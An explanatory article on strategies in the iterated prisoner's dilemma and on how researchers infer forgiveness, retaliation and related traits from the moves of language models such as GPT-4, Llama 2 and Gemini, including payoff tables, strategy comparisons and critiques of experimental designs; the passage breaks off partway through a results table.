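# Forgiveness, retaliation and inferred strategies of language models in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

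## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and its main strategies

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score lower if they both defect than if they both cooperate. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet for many rounds and see each other's past moves, so a player can answer a defection with another or forgive it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed the puzzle at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story of two prisoners who must decide whether to confess.

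Researchers now put large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, into the same game and try to work out what strategy they play. A strategy is a rule that gives a move for every possible history of the game. An observer normally sees only the moves, and inferring the strategy from them is difficult largely because different rules produce the same moves as long as both players cooperate.

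### A single round

The table gives the player's own payoff in each case, with the letter that game theorists use for it.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| Player defects | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) note in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* that these are the most common values in the literature. Two letters give the outcome of a round, with the player's own move first, so CD means that the player cooperated and the opponent defected.

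Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects, so it is the better move whatever the opponent does. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither player can gain by changing only their own move.

The definition usually also requires that 2R exceed T + S, as it does here (6 against 5). Otherwise, two players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by always cooperating. With these payoffs, taking turns averages 2.5 a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation and 1 for steady defection.

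### Known and unknown endings

Suppose both players know the game will last exactly ten rounds. Nothing comes after round ten, so they play it as a single round and defect. In round nine, they expect defection in round ten whatever they do, so cooperating gains them nothing and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, describes the game as unravelling back to the first move. This argument is called backward induction, and it works even if both players know only an upper limit on the number of rounds.

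The argument becomes less secure as it moves back from the last round. Defecting in round ten gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. Defecting in round nine does so only if the opponent's move in round ten is already settled. Extending the argument to earlier rounds requires each player to be sure that the other is rational, sure that the other is sure of it, and so on. A small doubt about any of this can make it sensible to cooperate for most of the game. People seem to behave accordingly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they play long games of fixed length much as they play games of uncertain length, except in the final few rounds.

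In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) ran the corresponding test on Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. Every model played every other and a copy of itself for ten rounds. When the prompt said the game would last at least ten rounds, all five cooperated throughout. When it said exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game and never earlier, while the other four still cooperated to the end. Those four would have scored more by defecting in the last round, whatever their opponent did. We can't tell from the moves alone whether they failed to look ahead or leaned towards cooperation.

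An uncertain ending removes the last round from which the unravelling starts. Let δ be the continuation probability, the chance that another round follows the present one. The expected length of the game is then 1/(1 − δ) rounds. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, for instance, ended their open-ended games with probability 0.05 after each round, which makes δ 0.95 and the expected length 20. (The letter w is a trap for anyone comparing papers. Axelrod uses it for the weight of the next move relative to the present one, which does the same work as δ, while Pal and colleagues use it for the stopping probability, 1 − δ.)

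Against an opponent who cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, cooperating throughout yields 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which sums to 3/(1 − δ). Defecting at once yields 5 and then 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is therefore at least as good when δ ≥ 1/2 or, for general payoffs, when δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

An opponent who only copies the player's last move is a weaker deterrent. The player can defect once for 5, get 0 in the second round by cooperating while the opponent copies the defection, and return to mutual cooperation in the third. The first two rounds are then worth 5, against 3 + 3δ for cooperating in both, so cooperating is at least as good only if the continuation probability δ is at least 2/3.

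A long enough future makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium at any δ, since neither gains by cooperating alone. Axelrod proves that when the future matters enough, no strategy is best against every opponent, because it is best to defect against a player who always defects but to cooperate with one who would never forgive a defection.

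### The strategies as probabilities

Most well-known strategies depend only on the previous round. Game theorists call them memory-one strategies and write each as five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

| Strategy | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate (ALLC) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
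| Always defect (ALLD) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Suspicious TFT | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous TFT | 1 | 1 | q | 1 | q |
| Grim trigger (GRIM) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift (WSLS) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forgiver | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

TFT cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, so its probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD are 1, 0, 1 and 0. Suspicious TFT also copies but opens with a defection. Generous TFT cooperates after an opponent's defection with some small probability q. GRIM cooperates until a defection occurs and then defects forever. It only needs to remember the last round, because once it has defected, the last outcome can only be DC or DD, and it defects after both. WSLS repeats its move after a good payoff (5 or 3) and switches after a bad one (1 or 0). Forgiver defects once after being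 exploited and then cooperates again, whatever the opponent did in the meantime.

Tit-for-two-tats doesn't fit in the table because it defects only after the opponent has defected twice in a row, so it has to remember two rounds. Fully describing a memory-two strategy takes 21 probabilities: one for the opening, four for the second round and sixteen for the rounds after that.

TFT, GRIM, WSLS and Forgiver all open with cooperation, continue it after CC and defect after CD. They differ only in what they do after DC and after DD, and between them they cover the four possible combinations. The moves of a player who has never defected therefore fit all four strategies equally well. Against ALLD, which always defects, WSLS and Forgiver still look the same, since both alternate between C and D. So do TFT and GRIM, which cooperate once and then defect for good.

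Li designed a tournament program called Adaptive Pavlov, which had to identify its opponent early in the game and then play the best reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a three-move probe that opened with a defection could have distinguished between the strategies on a list of familiar ones, but it would have ruled out cooperation with GRIM. Li had the program play TFT for the first six rounds instead. This kept cooperation with GRIM possible but revealed less, because a program playing TFT never defects first and so can't distinguish between opponents that also never defect first.

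### One mistake

The differences between the strategies become clear when a player makes a mistake. Suppose that two copies of the same strategy have been cooperating and one player defects by accident. The table shows the game from that player's side.

| Both players use | Mistake | Next round | Two rounds later | Three rounds later | Average from then on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | DC | CD | DC | CD | 2.5 |
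| GRIM | DC | DD | DD | DD | 1 |
| WSLS | DC | DD | CC | CC | 3 |
| Forgiver | DC | CD | DC | CD | 2.5 |

If one of two TFT players defects by mistake, that player cooperates in the next round while the other copies the defection. They then swap roles every round, earning 5 and 0 in turn. Two GRIM players never return to mutual cooperation. With two WSLS players, the one who erred earns 5 and repeats the defection, while the victim earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch back to cooperation two rounds after the mistake. Two Forgivers do no better than two TFT players. The one who erred returns to cooperation just as the victim retaliates for a single round, and because that retaliation exploits a cooperator, the roles reverse.

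That last result is surprising for a strategy called Forgiver. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) argued for the strategy in a version of the game where players move in turn. In that version, a pair of Forgivers recovers from an accident within three rounds, while WSLS pairs do not. The finding doesn't carry over to the language model experiments described here, because both players choose at the same time.

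Forgiver still has an advantage over TFT in the simultaneous game, but only after a second mistake. That mistake restores cooperation between TFT players if the one due to defect cooperates, but locks them into mutual defection if the one due to cooperate defects. Over a long game with errors, a TFT pair spends equal time in all four outcomes and averages (3 + 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 2.25. Either mistake restores cooperation between Forgivers, in the second case after one round of DD. When errors are rare, a Forgiver pair cooperates about half the time and alternates the other half, averaging about 2.75.

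More lenient strategies recover from a single defection differently. Two tit-for-two-tats players ignore it and keep cooperating. Two generous TFT players alternate defections as TFT players do, but in each round the player who was just defected against has a probability q of cooperating anyway, which ends the alternation.

Evolutionary simulations, in which strategies that score well become more common, show the value of recovering from errors. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, found WSLS unexpectedly successful in populations of error-prone strategies. According to the encyclopedia, 90% of their runs ended in steady cooperation, and strategies close to WSLS dominated nearly 92% of those.

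### What forgiveness costs

The same leniency lowers a player's score against an opponent who means to exploit it. In ten rounds with ALLD, TFT gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, for a total of 9. Tit-for-two-tats gets 0 in the first two rounds and finishes with 8. WSLS and Forgiver return to cooperation every second round and finish with 5, and ALLC finishes with 0. The defector's score differs more. ALLD earns 14 against TFT but 30 against WSLS or Forgiver, the same as it would earn from ten rounds of mutual cooperation.

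With the specific payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting twice in a row against Forgiver earns 5 + 1, the same total as the 3 + 3 from cooperating twice. If there is any chance that the game stops between the two rounds, defecting is better because the 5 comes first. This is why Pal and colleagues found that Forgiver, paired with itself, is an equilibrium only when the stopping probability is zero. WSLS has the same weakness for the same reason.

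In a very long game, generous TFT can forgive a defection with probability q of at most 1/3 without making defection profitable. An opponent who defects once and then cooperates gains 2 in that round and loses 3(1 − q) on average in the next, so deterring a single defection requires q to be at most 1/3. An opponent who always defects averages 5q + (1 − q) per round, which exceeds the 3 from mutual cooperation only if q is above 1/2. The encyclopedia's general formula also yields 1/3 here, although the entry prints 25%. When both players use generous TFT with q = 1/3, a mistaken defection is followed by a return to mutual cooperation after three rounds on average, counting the mistake itself.

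Tit-for-two-tats has a different hole. An opponent who alternates defection and cooperation never triggers it, and averages 4 a round.

Zagorsky and colleagues calculated both the gain and the loss from forgiveness, again for the alternating game with errors. When cooperation reduced the giver's payoff by 1 and raised the receiver's by 3, Forgiver earned 174.8 against its own copy, while TFT earned 104.5 against its own. Against ALLD, Forgiver lost 36.1, while TFT earned 5.1. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how much the receiver benefits from cooperation. At a benefit of 3, 77% of random starting populations settled into a cooperative mixture led by Forgiver. At a benefit of 2, only 33% settled into a mixture that included Forgiver, and 52% settled on GRIM.

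### Three things called forgiveness

The vocabulary comes from two computer tournaments that Axelrod ran around 1980. Fourteen programs entered the first and sixty-two the second, and TFT, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won both. Axelrod attributed its success to being nice (never the first to defect), retaliatory, forgiving and clear. TFT has not always ranked first since then; in a close repeat of the tournament in the 2000s, it came fourteenth of fifty. Researchers still use Axelrod's terms, and Fontana, Pierri and Aiello report that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are "nicer" than people.

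The term "forgiving" is confusing because it refers to at least three different behaviours, each of which belongs to a different column of the strategy table.

The probability of cooperating after CD is the probability that a player cooperates immediately after the opponent has exploited it. ALLC always cooperates in this case, generous TFT sometimes does, and TFT, GRIM, WSLS and Forgiver never do.

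A player may instead defect until the opponent cooperates again and then resume cooperating, which shows in how often it cooperates after DC. This is forgiveness in Axelrod's sense, and *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026) describes it as resuming cooperation once an opponent reforms. TFT and Forgiver have it, while GRIM and WSLS lack it. This sense also fits GPT-4's refusal to cooperate again after a single defection, although Akata and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, got it to resume by telling it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. The DC column is also ambiguous, because DC can arise when a retaliating player meets renewed cooperation or when a player defects unprovoked. Cooperating next is forgiveness in the first case and more like remorse in the second, but a memory-one description gives both the same probability.

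A player may also cooperate after a round in which both sides defected (DD). WSLS and Forgiver always do this, generous TFT sometimes does, and TFT and GRIM never do.

Some measures in the literature combine these columns. Singh and colleagues count an opponent's defection as forgiven if the player cooperates in the next round, whatever the player did when the opponent defected, so their score pools the cases after CD with those after DD. On that measure, Forgiver scores one half against an opponent who always defects and zero against one who defects only once during steady cooperation.

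## Testing how a model responds to one defection

A direct way to test whether a player forgives is to defect against it once, cooperate from then on, and see whether it returns to cooperating. Akata and colleagues ran this test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, a 2023 preprint published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. After the one defection, GPT-4 never cooperated again. This result is hard to interpret because the opponent never punishes defection, so a player scores more by continuing to defect than by forgiving.

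### The experiment

The prompt told GPT-4 that it would play ten rounds with the same player and gave the points for each outcome: 10 for defecting on a cooperator, 8 each for mutual cooperation, 5 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. The moves had neutral names, Option F and Option J, so GPT-4 could not react to the words "cooperate" and "defect". Before each round, the prompt listed the earlier moves and points. GPT-4 answered with a single letter and no reasoning.

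Akata and colleagues set GPT-4's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to 0 and took whichever letter the model assigned the higher probability. The record of each game therefore shows ten moves but not the probabilities behind them. A model that assigned cooperation a 49% probability in every round would produce the same record of ten defections as one that assigned it 1%.

Three of the opponents were simple programs: ALLC, ALLD and one that defects in round one and cooperates in the other nine. The table compares GPT-4's defection rates, taken from a heat map in the paper, with those that familiar strategies would produce in ten rounds.

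| Player | Against ALLC | Against ALLD | Against the opponent that defects once |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TFT | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Forgiver | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| WSLS | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| GRIM | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 90% | 90% |

GPT-4 matches GRIM in every column, but the last two are both needed to distinguish GRIM from TFT and WSLS. The last column, against the opponent that defects once, rules out TFT but not WSLS, which would also defect in nine rounds out of ten because each defection there earns it 10. The game with ALLD rules out WSLS.

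GPT-4 also played five language models, one of them a copy of itself. It cooperated in all ten rounds with its copy, with Llama 2 70B and with text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model. Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 never defected against anyone, even ALLD. That could be unconditional cooperation or a fixed preference for one letter. Such a preference is a real possibility, since the researchers left out several smaller models for picking whichever option came first more than 95% of the time.

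The game with text-davinci-003, another OpenAI model, supports the GRIM reading. GPT-4 defected eight times and scored 83, which is only possible if both models cooperated in one round, both defected in one, only text-davinci-003 defected in one, and only GPT-4 defected in the other seven. So GPT-4 also kept defecting against an unscripted opponent that mostly cooperated.

Claude 2, an Anthropic model, is the exception. Against it the heat map in *Playing repeated games with large language models* gives GPT-4 seven defections and 43 points, which requires one round of mutual cooperation, seven of mutual defection and two in which Claude 2 exploited GPT-4. An opponent can exploit a true GRIM player only once. In a second game, with Claude 2 as the first player, Claude 2's score of 68 implies that it exploited GPT-4 three times. *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative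 behavior* describes GPT-4 as behaving like a trigger strategy that always defects after one defection. That fits the simple programs, but it is too strong as a general rule. (Maximum-likelihood methods deal with such near matches by allowing a strategy some errors.)

### What refusing to forgive earned

Against the opponent that defects once, GPT-4 earned 0 in the first round and 10 in each of the next nine, for a total of 90, the most a player who opens with cooperation can earn. Cooperating throughout would have earned 9 × 8, or 72. TFT would have retaliated in round two and then cooperated again, earning 0 + 10 + 8 × 8, or 74. Defecting in all ten rounds would have earned 95, the highest possible score.

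The opponent got 10 points in round one and nothing afterwards, and the two players together earned 100. If GPT-4 had cooperated throughout, the opponent would have earned 82 and the pair 154. If GPT-4 had played TFT, each side would have earned 74, for a joint 148. A pair earns 16 points in a round of mutual cooperation and 10 in any other round, so the joint total depends only on how many rounds both players cooperated in.

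If GPT-4 had forgiven as TFT does, it would have scored 16 points fewer and its opponent 64 more. Whether GPT-4 was unforgiving or just good at the game depends on why it kept defecting.

### Grudge or exploitation

A player with a grudge defects because the opponent once defected, while an exploitative player defects because the opponent lets it. Both make the same moves against this opponent from round two onwards, and both earn 90.

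Akata and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem when they note that continual defection is the equilibrium policy in a game whose length both players know. Equilibrium reasoning doesn't explain GPT-4's moves, even if some of them agree with it. A player following that equilibrium would defect from round one against everyone, but GPT-4 opened with cooperation. It also cooperated in the tenth round with ALLC and with its own copy, where defecting would have earned 2 more points at no risk.

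The games with ALLC are better evidence for a grudge. GPT-4 could have earned 100 points by defecting throughout, but it scored only 80. A model that was just maximizing its score would not have done that, so the first defection must have affected how GPT-4 played.

The opponent's one defection may have mattered in another way, though, by prompting GPT-4 to defect and so revealing that the opponent wouldn't retaliate. GPT-4 defected in round two, and the opponent cooperated in round three and after each further defection. GPT-4 never defected against ALLC, so those games gave it no such evidence. A player that would never defect first might still keep defecting, for 10 points a round, once it had evidence that the opponent doesn't retaliate. The comparison with ALLC shows that GPT-4 didn't start exploiting a cooperator unprovoked, but it doesn't show why GPT-4 kept defecting once it had started.

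### Changing what GPT-4 was told

The researchers first checked whether the wording of the prompt had caused the result. They randomised the order of the two options, swapped F and J for other pairs of letters, and described the payoffs as points, dollars or coins. They also tried two cover stories, an explicit goal, longer games and payoffs described in words. Across the combinations of letters and units, GPT-4 and the opponent cooperated together in at most one round in ten, except in two versions that used coins. TFT would have reached eight in ten. Akata and colleagues conclude that no particular feature of the prompt explains the reluctance to forgive. That seems right for most versions, but the two exceptions show that changing the unit of payment can sometimes restore some cooperation.

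Another run tested whether GPT-4 had failed to notice that the opponent wanted to cooperate again. The prompt said that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, which earns the maximum of 95 points, so its unforgiving play didn't depend on misreading the opponent. This result somewhat favours exploitation over retaliation as the explanation, but doesn't settle the matter, because the prompt also announced a defection and GPT-4 could have been retaliating in advance. Telling GPT-4 that the opponent would cooperate in every round would have been a cleaner comparison, since it removes the provocation.

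Adding a sentence to GPT-4's prompt saying that other players sometimes make mistakes had the opposite effect. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had found that people forgive more readily when they know this, and GPT-4 also started cooperating again, from round three according to the preprint of *Playing repeated games with large language models*. TFT likewise retaliates in round two and cooperates from round three, which earns 74 points. The opponent's moves hadn't changed and the game still had a known end, so GPT-4 would have earned 16 points more by continuing to defect.

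This result has at least two possible explanations. The sentence may have led GPT-4 to treat the defection as an accident rather than a sign of bad intent, or it may have worked as a hint that the experimenter wanted forgiveness. GPT-4's moves are consistent with both. Either way, "GPT-4 never forgives" holds only for prompts that give it no reason to excuse the other player, so a strategy inferred from a single prompt depends on that prompt as well as on the model.

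In further runs, GPT-4 did not change its behaviour in the last round or when the researchers varied the probability that the game would continue. People often cooperate more when further rounds are likely. Akata and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may lack a mechanism for backward induction and long-term planning. The run with the announced plan is consistent with this, because when the opponent's moves are fixed in advance, defecting earns more in every round, and a player can see that without looking ahead.

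### GPT-4 against people

Unlike the simple programs, people can retaliate and forgive. In the last experiment, 195 participants played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, as well as a coordination game. They knew that their opponent might be a person or an artificial agent, but it was always GPT-4. One group played against the ordinary version, and the other played against a version that had to predict the participant's move before choosing its own.

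The prediction step made no detectable difference to participants' scores in the prisoner's dilemma (P = 0.64), and the data were about five times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one (Bayes factor = 0.2). Mutual cooperation did rise slightly (P = 0.01). Both results pool the rounds that followed a participant's defection with all the others, so they provide little evidence about whether GPT-4 forgives a person who returns to cooperation.

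### An opponent that can punish

To distinguish a grudge from exploitation, a test must use an opponent against whom refusing to forgive lowers the player's score. Suspicious TFT is the simplest candidate, since it defects first and then copies the player's previous move. However, a player who retaliates even once starts an endless exchange of defections, so the test penalises TFT as heavily as GRIM.

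A better opponent would keep cooperating after the player retaliates once. For example, it could defect in round one, cooperate in rounds two and three whatever the player does, and copy the player's previous move from round four onwards. The table shows the player's score over ten rounds, using the payoffs 10, 8, 5 and 0.

| Player | Defects once, then always cooperates | Suspicious TFT | Accepts one retaliation, then copies |
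|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| TFT | 74 | 50 | 74 |
| GRIM | 90 | 50 | 55 |
| WSLS | 90 | 45 | 55 |
| ALLD | 95 | 50 | 60 |

GRIM scores 16 points more than TFT in the original test, but 19 points fewer against the opponent in the last column. A model that was defecting only to exploit a harmless opponent now has a reason to return to cooperation, and one that keeps defecting loses points by doing so. The moves also separate GRIM from WSLS, because both reach mutual defection in round four, after which WSLS switches to cooperation and GRIM keeps defecting.

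Researchers can also tell the player what the opponent will do. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had people play against a robot they knew was using GRIM, and varied the continuation probability. Cooperating was the best reply when that probability was above 0.5, and defecting was best when it was below. Because participants did not have to guess the robot's strategy and had no person to feel kind or spiteful towards, the researchers could sort play into six categories, including optimal play and a bias for or against cooperation. The same design would suit a language model, but only for measuring exploitation, because a GRIM robot never defects first and so the player has nothing to forgive.

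### An uncertain end

If a model knows which round is last, it may defect near the end because the opponent has little or no time left to retaliate. A continuation probability of 0.9 removes that explanation and keeps the expected length at ten rounds. With Akata's payoffs, cooperating with a GRIM or TFT opponent scores at least as well as defecting when the continuation probability is at least (10 − 8)/(10 − 5), or 0.4. Against an opponent that always cooperates after its first move, defecting is the best reply however the game ends, because that opponent never retaliates.

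Some models do adjust to how long the game is likely to last. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) put models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into tournaments in which the prompt gave the chance that the game would end after each round. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* reports that when this chance was 75%, Google's Gemini cooperated only 2.2% of the time, while OpenAI's model kept cooperating. Gemini's choice was sound, because a 25% chance of another round is too low to sustain cooperation with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

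A model can still miscalculate how long the game will last. In one explanation the study collected, Gemini argued for cooperation because it took a 75% chance of stopping to mean an expected four rounds. The correct figure is 1/0.75, or about 1.3 rounds; four rounds would be correct for a 25% chance. It therefore helps to ask a model how long it expects the game to last before interpreting its play. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) used comprehension questions and compared Llama 2's accuracy under different versions of the prompt.

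### When the defection comes

In Akata et al.'s test, the opponent defects in round one, before the players have cooperated. A player might judge the opponent by that first move and respond differently to a defection after a long run of cooperation. The game with text-davinci-003 is some evidence that GPT-4 would also punish an opponent it had cooperated with, but it is weak because it comes from a single game.

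*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) varies the timing of the defection by giving the model written histories instead of a live game. To test whether the model forgives at once, one history has the other player cooperate for three rounds and then defect in the most recent one. To test whether it forgives an opponent who has reformed, another places the defection earlier and has the other player cooperate in the last two rounds to signal that it wants to rebuild trust. A third adds an apology. Written histories put every model in the same position, but a model might never have reached that position by its own play.

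The overall defection rate also depends on when the provoking defection occurs. GRIM defects in 90% of rounds if the provocation comes in round one, 50% if it comes in round five and 10% if it comes in round nine. A fair comparison has to count only the rounds after the provocation, and there must be enough of them for the player to return to cooperating.

The amount of history in the prompt matters for the same reason. The prompt in *Nicer Than Humans* lists only the most recent rounds and running totals of each player's moves and points. Once an early defection drops off the list, the model can tell from the totals that it happened but not when. If the model then starts cooperating again, the reason may be the missing round more than forgiveness.

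### Repeated runs

The rates in Akata's heat map are all multiples of 10%, and the scores are consistent with single games of ten rounds. GPT-4's nine defections against the opponent that defects once therefore appear to come from one game. They are closer to one observation than to nine, because each prompt after the second round included GPT-4's earlier defections. Running the same prompt again at temperature 0 would mostly reproduce the same game, so repetition is informative only if something varies between runs, such as the order of the options, the wording or the random sampling of answers.

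*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, running each condition 30 times with ten rounds a game. The opponents were TFT, ALLC, ALLD and a player that chooses at random. TFT can punish, but it never defects first, so games against it don't show how a nice model responds to a defection. ALLD never cooperates. The random player sometimes returns to cooperation, but regardless of what the model does. An opponent that defects once and can then punish would fill this gap, and 30 runs would be a reasonable start, though if a model forgave in none of them, its true rate of forgiveness could still be nearly 10%.

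## Scoring niceness, forgiveness and retaliation

Researchers can tell from the moves whether a player forgave a single defection, but they need a counting rule for a game of 100 rounds with dozens of defections. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello used such a rule to reduce each game to five trait scores. Small choices in these rules determine what counts as forgiveness and explain how a model can score as both nice and a troublemaker.

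### The five formulas

Take an invented game of eight rounds.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player | C | C | D | D | C | C | C | D |
| Opponent | C | D | C | C | C | D | C | C |

The table below gives the formulas and the player's scores, with N for the number of rounds.

| Trait | Formula | Score in this game |
|---|---|---|
| Nice | 1 if the player is not the first to defect, otherwise 0 | 1 |
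| Forgiving | forgiven defections / (opponent's defections + penalties) | 2/(2 + 1) = 0.67 |
| Retaliatory | reactions / provocations | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Troublemaking | uncalled defections / occasions to provoke | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Emulative | mimics / (N − 1) | 4/7 = 0.57 |

The player is nice because the opponent defected first, in round two. Nanni's master's thesis uses the same formulas and adds that neither player is nice if both defect for the first time in the same round.

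An uncalled defection is one that follows the other player's cooperation or opens the game. An uncalled defection by the opponent is a provocation, and the player counts as reacting to it if they defect in the next round. Both of the opponent's defections here are provocations, but the player reacted only to the one in round two. The player's own uncalled defections came in rounds four and eight. The opponent cooperated in five of the first seven rounds, which gave the player five occasions to provoke. Taken literally, this score can exceed 1, because an opening defection counts as uncalled but has no earlier round to count as an occasion. A mimic is a move that repeats the opponent's previous one, as in rounds two, three, five and six.

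The forgiving score adds a penalty to the denominator each time the opponent seeks forgiveness by cooperating after a defection and the player keeps defecting. The player incurred this penalty once, by defecting in round four after the opponent had cooperated in round three.

The formula doesn't specify how soon a player must cooperate for a defection to count as forgiven. The score of 0.67 counts any later return to cooperation, including the one in round five. If only cooperation in the next round counted, the score would be 0.33. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello cite TFT as a strategy that is nice, forgiving and retaliatory. This is true only on the broader count, because TFT never cooperates in the round after an opponent's defection. On the narrower count, a player either forgives a provocation or retaliates against it, so few players could score high on both forgiveness and retaliation. Anyone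 reusing the formula should state which count they use.

### What the scores mix together

The player's defection in round four counts twice, as a penalty under forgiving and as an uncalled defection under troublemaking. A long grudge therefore raises the troublemaking score just as unprovoked aggression does. GRIM is nice, but its troublemaking score rises towards 1 once an opponent has defected.

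GRIM's retaliatory score, by contrast, is based on at most two provocations in a game of 100 rounds. An opponent's defection counts as a provocation only if the player cooperated in the round before, and GRIM stops cooperating after the opponent's first defection.

Niceness depends on the opponent as well as the player. Suppose a player means to cooperate until the opponent defects but has a 1% chance of defecting by mistake in each round. Against ALLD, the player only has to get through the first round and is nice in 99% of games. Against an opponent who cooperates 90% of the time, the figure is about 91%. Against ALLC, the player has to get through all 100 rounds and is nice in only 37% of games. A fall in niceness from one opponent to another may therefore reflect the number of rounds the player has to get through more than any change in how it plays.

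Some scores don't exist at the extremes. No player can forgive an opponent who never defects, or provoke one who never cooperates.

### Three models against random opponents

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello tested Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, in their 70-billion-parameter chat versions, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each opponent cooperated at random with a fixed probability α, which ranged from 0 (ALLD) to 1 (ALLC) across opponents. Every model played 100 games of 100 rounds at each value of α, at a temperature of 0.7. The appendix to *Nicer Than Humans* shows that the payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, the moves were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", and the prompt included the number of rounds and the objective of scoring as many points as possible in the long run.

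A random opponent makes the scores easy to compare because the model's moves can't affect the opponent's. It also means that defecting always scores higher on average. If the opponent cooperates with probability α, cooperating earns an average of 3α points a round, while defecting earns 5α + (1 − α), or 1 + 4α. The difference, 1 + α, grows as the opponent becomes more cooperative. A model that cooperates more as α rises is therefore responding to its opponent but not maximizing its score.

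#### Checking that the model understood

A model that has misread the payoffs can still produce a plausible list of moves. To check for this, the researchers replaced the request for a move with questions about the rules (such as the lowest payoff in a round or the payoff for a given pair of moves), the history (such as what a player did in round five) and the current totals. They asked these in every round of three 100-round games, and accuracy was mostly between 80% and 100%.

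The researchers changed the prompt because of the checks. In an early version, Llama 2 had to add up the moves and points itself and often got the totals wrong. Its answers became nearly perfect once the prompt included the totals. Telling the model to think step by step didn't help.

A model can pass these checks by reading the prompt correctly, without working out how its opponent behaves. Nanni came closer to testing the latter by having GPT-4o-mini discuss each move with a second copy of the model acting as adviser. The opponents were ALLC, ALLD and TFT, which are all fully predictable, yet the pair predicted the opponent's next move correctly only 58% to 66% of the time, depending on the cover story.

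#### The ten-round memory window

The researchers also had to decide how much of the game's history to include in the prompt. Against ALLD, which always defects, Llama 2 moved to steady defection within about five to ten rounds. When the prompt included the full history, it then began cooperating again, and after round 50 it always cooperated. When the prompt included only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting to the end.

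*Nicer Than Humans* suggests that the drift may occur because Llama 2 prefers positive ideas, such as cooperation, or because it has trouble drawing conclusions from long prompts. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Neutral names for the moves would have helped, because they should remove any preference for the word "cooperate" but not any trouble with long prompts. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 each behaved much the same with either amount of history. GPT-3.5 never stopped cooperating entirely, settling at about 20% cooperation against ALLD.

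Fontana, Pierri and Aiello chose the ten-round window for all later games because it led Llama 2 to defect against ALLD, a strategy that always defects. They considered defection the only logical reply. This is a sensible way to find a working prompt, but it means that Llama 2's toughness towards hostile opponents is partly a result of their choice. Its leniency towards milder opponents is better evidence of how it plays, because they did not tune the prompt to produce it.

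Longer memory does not generally produce this drift. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied the visible history from 0 to 80 rounds in social dilemmas between copies of the same model, and found that longer recall eroded cooperation. *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) found the same effect in Gemini 2.0 Flash agents that moved around a plane and played their neighbours. Even minimal memory sharply reduced cooperation, and the agents' written reasoning interpreted the past more negatively as memory grew. Unlike ALLD, the opponents in both studies could respond to earlier moves, so one bad round could lead to repeated defection on both sides. Trait scores should be reported with the length of history the model could see.

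### Cooperation, traits and fitted strategies

The three models responded to friendlier opponents in different ways.

| Model | Cooperation as α rises | Traits | Best-fitting strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Near 0 up to α = 0.4, then a steep rise centred between 0.6 and 0.7 | Nice; forgiving and seldom retaliatory towards friendlier opponents | GRIM, then ALLC above about 0.6 |
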